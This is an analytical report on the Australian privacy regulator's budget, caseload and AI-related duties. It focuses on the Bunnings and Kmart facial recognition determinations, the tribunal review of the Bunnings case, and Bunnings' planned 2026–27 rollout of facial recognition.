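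In October 2026, the office rewrote the statement. *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*, a page on APS AI Tracker, lists the new disclosures. The site uses an AI model to summarise changes in agencies' statements. The OAIC now uses AI in its corporate work, in services to the public and in managing cases, where AI summarises material and sorts data. It is also trying out tools to spot regulatory risks. It has appointed a Chief AI Officer, keeps a register of its AI uses and commits to not letting AI make statutory or administrative decisions.

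That undertaking does not fully settle whether the new duty applies to the OAIC, because the duty also covers programs that substantially help a person to decide. If staff rely on an AI summary of a complaint when deciding whether to investigate it, the OAIC will have to work out whether the program substantially helps them decide, as the bank must with its loan officers.

### Money, staff and cases

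The OAIC took on this work with a shrinking budget. It lost operating funds in the May 2024 federal budget and redesigned its structure that year, partly for that reason. At a public event in 2024, Kind was asked what she would want if she could have anything, and she answered "an unlimited enforcement budget". Biometric Update's *Facial recognition named an oversight priority by Australian Information Commissioner* reported in July 2025 that the office was expected to pursue its new priorities with 30% fewer staff. According to IDM, departmental funding fell 8%, from $39.753 million in 2025–26 to $36.576 million in 2026–27, while average staffing fell only from 176 to 175.

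The OAIC received 53% more matters in 2025–26 than in the year before and finished 15% more. In 2024–25, it had finished 7,907 matters, 190 more than it received, but in 2025–26 it received 2,677 more than it finished. These totals include freedom of information cases. For privacy cases alone, the OAIC told the Senate in February 2026 that volumes had risen by 72% and that it had finalised 34% more than in the same period a year earlier.

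The average time to close a privacy complaint nevertheless fell from 7.6 months to 6. According to iTnews' *Privacy watchdog to refocus on "systemic harms and market practices"* (2026), Kind wrote that the office would probably not make substantial progress on new individual complaints for six to 12 months after people lodged them. She added that some complaints might not warrant investigation even if they would establish a breach. Because the average covers only closed cases, it can fall while new complaints wait, particularly if the office closes simple ones quickly.

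A good argument for this approach is that one determination about pixels may change hundreds of websites, while a year spent on individual complaints might change very few. But it disadvantages people whose complaints about an AI system are serious for them but do not reveal a wider pattern. The office also has new duties, including a children's online privacy code and, by its own estimate, more than 100,000 small businesses that lost their exemption from the Privacy Act when they entered the anti-money-laundering regime. With this much other work, a technically difficult investigation into an AI developer would be easy to put off.

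### Court cases and performance measures

The OAIC has so far used its strongest power against companies that failed to protect data. Neither the penalty against Australian Clinical Labs nor the case against Optus over its 2022 data breach concerns AI. In its 2026–27 plan, the OAIC promises to continue proceedings against "a number of entities" but does not name them.

Breach cases are probably easier to bring than cases about AI training. Everyone agrees that hackers should not have had the data, so the argument is mainly about whether the company's security was reasonable. In an AI training case, the Commissioner might first have to persuade a judge that the practice was unlawful.

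None of the eight performance measures for 2026–27 tracks what happens to AI or facial recognition. Two measure the age of cases and the speed of work. Three rely on surveys of stakeholders, one counts the freedom of information recommendations that agencies accept, and one is based on asking staff whether their workgroup has the right skills. Under the remaining measure, the office must base its initial assessments on data when it makes proactive preliminary inquiries, so it could score 100% with a single inquiry on any subject.

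The closest thing to a measure of the OAIC's AI work is the survey on how well it advances online privacy protection. Respondents rate statements from 1 to 5, and the office converts the average into a score out of 100, which it aims to raise each year. A popular children's code could raise the score even if the office did no work on AI that year.

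## Facial recognition: the priority tested in shops and tribunals

The OAIC named facial recognition in every plan from 2022 onwards. It had already made two determinations about the technology in 2021, when Angelene Falk found that the convenience store chain 7-Eleven and the American company Clearview AI had collected face templates without consent. 7-Eleven had photographed customers as they answered feedback surveys on tablets in its shops. Clearview had scraped billions of photographs from the web to build a face search engine for police.

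The OAIC was eventually satisfied with 7-Eleven, according to Biometric Update's *Australian privacy commissioner puts facial recognition on watch in new plan*. Clearview challenged the OAIC's determination, but in 2023 a tribunal agreed that the company had collected sensitive information without consent. Clearview then withdrew its challenge, and in August 2024 Carly Kind announced that the OAIC would take no further action against it.

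### How a shop system works

Bunnings used CCTV cameras to film everyone who walked into a store. Software turned each face into a numerical template and compared it with the templates of people on a watchlist. Pinsent Masons' *Australian tribunal decision helps shape how businesses use facial recognition technology* reports that Bunnings had listed a few hundred people for actual or suspected violent or criminal conduct. Their pictures came from Bunnings' own cameras and from state police.

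When the software found a match, it alerted a small group of staff, who checked the match and could remove the person or call the police. Otherwise, it deleted the facial image and the template after an average of 4.17 milliseconds, according to KWM's *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*.

Bunnings argued that it had not collected the unmatched faces, because it held them only briefly in a computer's working memory. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation collects personal information only if it does so for inclusion in a record. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviewed the case in 2026, rejected the argument, finding that working memory is a record and that the Act sets no minimum time for holding information. Unlike a guard who glances at a face, a computer has to record the face to compare it with others.

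Bunnings also argued that the camera images were "samples" and that only the templates made from them were sensitive. The tribunal rejected that too, building on the Clearview ruling. An ordinary photograph of a face is not always biometric information, but it is when a company collects it to identify people automatically.

Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC* says the ruling also affects AI developers, because a company that derives personal information from other data has collected that information, even if it never saves the original data. The OAIC had taken a similar view of inferred information in its 2024 AI guides.

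### The Bunnings determination

The consumer group CHOICE reported on Bunnings' cameras in 2022, and the OAIC opened its investigation that July, as Sparke Helmore's *Facial recognition practices found to breach the Privacy Act* recounts. Bunnings had run the facial recognition system from November 2018 to November 2021. The OAIC has given the number of stores as both 62 and 63, probably because Bunnings trialled the system in one store for two months and then used it in 62, as Bishop's *To scan or not to scan* describes.

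Kind made her determination on 29 October 2024 and published it on 19 November. She found that Bunnings had collected sensitive information without consent, failed to notify customers properly, left required details out of its privacy policy, and lacked adequate procedures. In OAIC's *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool*, she called facial recognition "the most intrusive option" and said Bunnings had probably scanned hundreds of thousands of people. She ordered Bunnings not to repeat the practice, to publish a statement and, after a year, to destroy the data it still held.

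Bunnings (2024) announced the same day that it would seek review. The tribunal heard the case afresh in October 2025 and gave its decision on 4 February 2026. It set aside the finding on consent and upheld the other three.

### Where the commissioner and the tribunal disagreed

Nobody claimed that shoppers had consented. Bunnings relied on the exceptions for serious threats and unlawful activity, and the argument was mainly about the second. Kind accepted that Bunnings had reason to suspect unlawful activity, which is a fairly easy test to meet. The dispute was over whether Bunnings reasonably believed scanning faces was necessary.

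Kind had judged that belief by asking whether the system was suitable, whether less intrusive alternatives existed, and whether the benefits were proportionate to the effect on privacy. The tribunal adopted the same test and reached the opposite conclusion.

| | Commissioner | Tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| Problem to solve | All retail crime in the stores, including first offences | Repeat offending by known people |
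| Suitability | Relevant to a small part of the threat; a mask or balaclava could defeat it | Worked in practice, because staff could remove known offenders early |
| Alternatives | Less intrusive methods should come first | Nothing else could identify repeat offenders in the same way |
| Proportionality | Covert, indiscriminate scanning outweighed the benefits | Serious violence and near-instant deletion justified a significant intrusion |

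Most of the disagreement follows from how each side defined the problem. A watchlist of a few hundred people does little about all crime in a hardware shop, and guards or better cameras might do more. But if the problem is known offenders coming back, recognising them at the door solves almost all of it. The tribunal's narrower definition is reasonable, since a company may tackle one part of a larger problem. It also favours the technology's sellers, because a retailer that defines its problem as whatever the software does will rarely find an alternative.

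The tribunal also asked less of Bunnings. It decided only whether Bunnings' view that facial recognition was necessary was reasonably open on the facts, not whether that view was correct. Squire Patton Boggs contrasts this with Kind's approach, which the firm thinks came close to demanding proof.

The two sides also disagreed about the meaning of "necessary". According to Pinsent Masons, the commissioner argued that it meant "essential". This was surprising, because the OAIC's own guidelines define it as more than helpful but less than essential. Kind had used that definition in the Kmart determination, two months before the hearing. The tribunal accepted the guidelines' definition.

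On proportionality, the tribunal gave weight to conditions at Bunnings that few other shops share. The stores are very large, have several entrances and let customers drive in, and they sell axes, drills and screwdrivers that offenders can use as weapons. Holding Redlich's *Learnings from the Bunnings FRT appeal* (2026) uses the tribunal's analogy of a sledgehammer and a nut to explain that the system was less heavy-handed, and the crime a bigger problem, than Kind had thought.

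### What the tribunal upheld

Bunnings' early signs mentioned only video surveillance. Later signs said that surveillance "may include facial recognition". The tribunal found this inadequate because the signs did not make clear that the system was in use or what it was for. Bunnings argued that disclosing the system in its privacy policy would alert offenders. Kind answered in 2024, in a passage that Lavan quotes, that a prominent notice would probably deter them, and the tribunal later agreed that advance notice can deter offending.

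The tribunal also found that Bunnings should have carried out a formal, documented risk assessment before it began using the system. The company had trained staff, limited access and consulted lawyers, but the tribunal considered these steps piecemeal.

Squire Patton Boggs' remark that the OAIC was right "about things that are not controversial" is fair for signs and policies but understates the importance of the ruling on collection. If Bunnings had won its argument that holding a face image for milliseconds was not collection, retailers could have scanned any number of shoppers whose faces produced no match, without notice, consent or an exception.

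Neither side took the matter further. Kind said in the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* that she had not filed an appeal, and described the decision as "a useful case study, rather than a green light". Bunnings accepted the criticism of its signs, processes and privacy policy. The tribunal has made the ruling a guidance decision, so its non-judicial members must generally take it into account in similar cases, which are likely to include Kmart's.

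### Kmart and refund fraud

Kmart, which belongs to the same corporate group as Bunnings, used facial recognition mainly to catch people trying to return goods they had never bought. It started using the system in one store in June 2020 and extended it to 27 more in the second half of 2021. The OAIC opened its investigation on 11 July 2022, and Kmart switched the system off four days later.

Kind's determination, *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)* (2025), describes a system that kept much more than Bunnings' did. It captured five or six images of each person at the entrance, made a template from the best one, and stored both in a database for that store. It did the same at the returns counter, then searched for a match. If a customer wanted a refund without a receipt, or met another of Kmart's criteria for suspicion, staff could pull up footage of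 that person entering, presumably to see whether they had brought the item with them. A second database, which the stores shared, listed people Kmart suspected of refund fraud.

On 26 August 2025, Kind found that Kmart had collected sensitive information without consent or a valid exception, had failed to notify customers properly, and had left required details out of its privacy policies. She accepted that refund fraud was unlawful, that Kmart had reason to suspect it, and that the manager behind the trial genuinely believed the system was necessary, but she did not accept that this belief was reasonable.

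**Suitability.** Kmart described five known techniques for refund fraud without acceptable proof of purchase. Kind found that the system was suited to detecting only some of them, and Kmart's own staff guides listed limits on what it could detect even in those cases. She also compared the fraud the system had prevented with Kmart's estimate of the total, and concluded that the system was only partially suitable. The OAIC blacked out the figures in the published version, so outsiders cannot check the comparison. Kmart blamed lockdowns and masks for the poor results and said its stores had used the system properly only in the last three or four months.

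**Alternatives.** Kmart argued that an alternative should count only if it was equally effective. Kind rejected this because shops normally combine several security measures, so the contribution of any one is hard to isolate. She suggested:

- moving the returns counter to the entrance, so that nobody could pick up an item inside and "return" it;
- putting radio tags on goods;
- hiring more loss-prevention staff;
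- requiring proof of purchase and photo identification for refunds.

The last of these would also involve collecting personal information, but only from people who wanted a refund. Kmart began requiring proof of purchase for change-of-mind returns in August 2024.

Kmart scanned everyone who entered to catch the small proportion who might commit refund fraud. In *Is there a place for facial recognition in Australian society*, Kind called this disproportionate but denied that her two determinations amounted to a ban.

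Kmart had described its "appropriate action" partly as checking whether a customer was in its database of suspects. Kind considered that circular, because checking a face database requires collecting faces. She instead defined the action as detecting and preventing fraudulent returns, which left room for other methods.

Kmart told SBS News that it was disappointed and considering an appeal. Its parent, Wesfarmers, said refund-related incidents had risen sharply without the system, according to iTnews' *Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy*. But the figures Wesfarmers cited start in August 2024, the month Kmart tightened its returns policy, so refused refunds may explain some of the rise.

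The case is now before the tribunal, which has scheduled hearings for early 2027. Kmart can point to the more lenient test of reasonable belief in the Bunnings ruling, and to its evidence that some people attempting fraudulent returns were violent. But refund fraud is usually less dangerous than an assault with a tool from the shelf, and Kmart kept facial data from people who had done nothing suspicious. Kmart also had more alternatives, since a shop can change its refund rules much more easily than it can stop a violent person from walking in.

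### Three years for an investigation

The OAIC aims to finish 80% of the investigations it opens itself within 12 months. The Bunnings investigation took about 27 months and the Kmart investigation more than 37. Two cases cannot show whether the office met its overall target, but these were the two the office named in its 2024–25 plan as its facial recognition work.

Much of the delay in the Kmart case came before the OAIC sent the company any findings to answer. Kmart replied to the OAIC's written questions in August and October 2022, but the office did not send its preliminary view until 27 February 2025. The final determination followed six months later. Kind may have wanted to settle the Bunnings case first, which would make sense legally but left Kmart waiting.

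The Bunnings matter lasted about 43 months, including the tribunal review. The tribunal will hear Kmart's case about four and a half years after the OAIC opened it. The office finished its later rental technology and tracking pixel investigations in less time, which suggests it has become faster.

### The guidance before and after the tribunal

The OAIC published its first guide to facial recognition in shops alongside the Bunnings determination in November 2024, more than two years after CHOICE's report. In the accompanying factsheet, *Facial recognition technology and privacy*, it told businesses to use the technology only when it was necessary and proportionate and when they could not reasonably achieve the purpose by less intrusive means. In a blog post published the same day, *Facial recognition technology in retail settings after the Bunnings decision*, Kind told retailers that they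 would also need to ensure people could give informed consent, a condition few shops open to the public could meet.

In its revised guide, *Facial Recognition Technology* (29 July 2026), the OAIC concedes that consent is often impractical in such places and is most likely to work where customers book or join in advance. The guide sets out two alternatives to consent. One is a law that explicitly requires or authorises facial recognition, such as South Australia's rule for venues licensed to run more than 30 gaming machines. The other is the pair of exceptions Bunnings relied on, and the guide uses that case as a worked example.

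The OAIC also asks for more preparation than before. In 2024 it called a privacy impact assessment best practice. It now says businesses "should" do one, and treats it as a reasonable step towards complying with APP 1. A chain can cover several shops in one assessment only if they are substantially similar, and should record why it thinks they are. It must take reasonable steps to notify everyone it scans, including people whose faces produce no match, and should generally delete the data of people without a match immediately.

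Some of the new advice goes beyond the Bunnings ruling. In the online version of the guide, the OAIC says a system might not be proportionate if it is only partially effective or catches only a narrow part of the conduct it targets. This is very close to Kind's reasoning about Kmart, which the tribunal has yet to review. If Kmart wins, the OAIC may have to rewrite that passage.

The guide also makes it hard for shops to judge whether theft justifies scanning every customer. The OAIC would allow this only for "very serious unlawful activity", but its examples include repeated theft. A supermarket with persistent shoplifters but little violence could conclude that its thefts qualify or that they don't.

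The OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* reports that 45% of Australians surveyed in 2026 regarded facial recognition as one of the biggest privacy risks they faced, up from 27% in 2023.

### Bunnings brings the cameras back

On 1 December 2026, Bunnings announced it would introduce facial recognition in most of its Australian stores. The rollout will start in South Australia in February 2027, extend to Victoria from the middle of the year, and reach the other states and territories by the end of 2027.

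Bunnings justifies its use of facial recognition on safety grounds. It recorded 8,066 threatening, aggressive, intimidating or violent events in its Australian stores in 2025–26, or about 22 a day, according to Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers' faces across Australia* (2026). Managing director Mike Schneider said repeat offenders were regularly responsible. The total is evidence of a serious problem for staff, but it doesn't measure how many of those events involved someone a watchlist could have identified. Bunnings is also adding entry and exit gates at 70 sites and will keep using guards, body-worn cameras and licence plate recognition.

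Tom Sulston of the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch told Information Age that facial recognition was unreliable and "fundamentally racist", and that employers could easily turn it on their own staff. John Pane of Electronic Frontiers Australia warned that it could produce false matches and be used beyond its original purpose. He also argued that cameras help to investigate crime, not prevent it. The evidence before the tribunal contradicts that last point, because staff had fewer violent incidents when they removed known offenders early than when they confronted people after an offence.

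Pane's other objection, that Bunnings treats every customer as a suspect until the software clears them, is harder to answer. The tribunal did not deny the intrusion, but allowed the scanning because it thought the violence was serious enough to justify it. Someone who gives more weight to the privacy of ordinary shoppers could accept the same evidence and still disagree.

The ruling also does not automatically cover the new system. It concerned a past trial in two states, and the tribunal relied partly on the deletion of unmatched faces within milliseconds. Bunnings now promises to delete them within two seconds. The new figure is a maximum, whereas the earlier one was an average, and two seconds still leaves little for a hacker to steal. But Bunnings would have to justify the new design separately and show that its smaller or quieter stores have problems like those the tribunal considered.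 The OAIC said that Bunnings had told it about the rollout, but that the regulator had played no part in "endorsing or approving" the plans.
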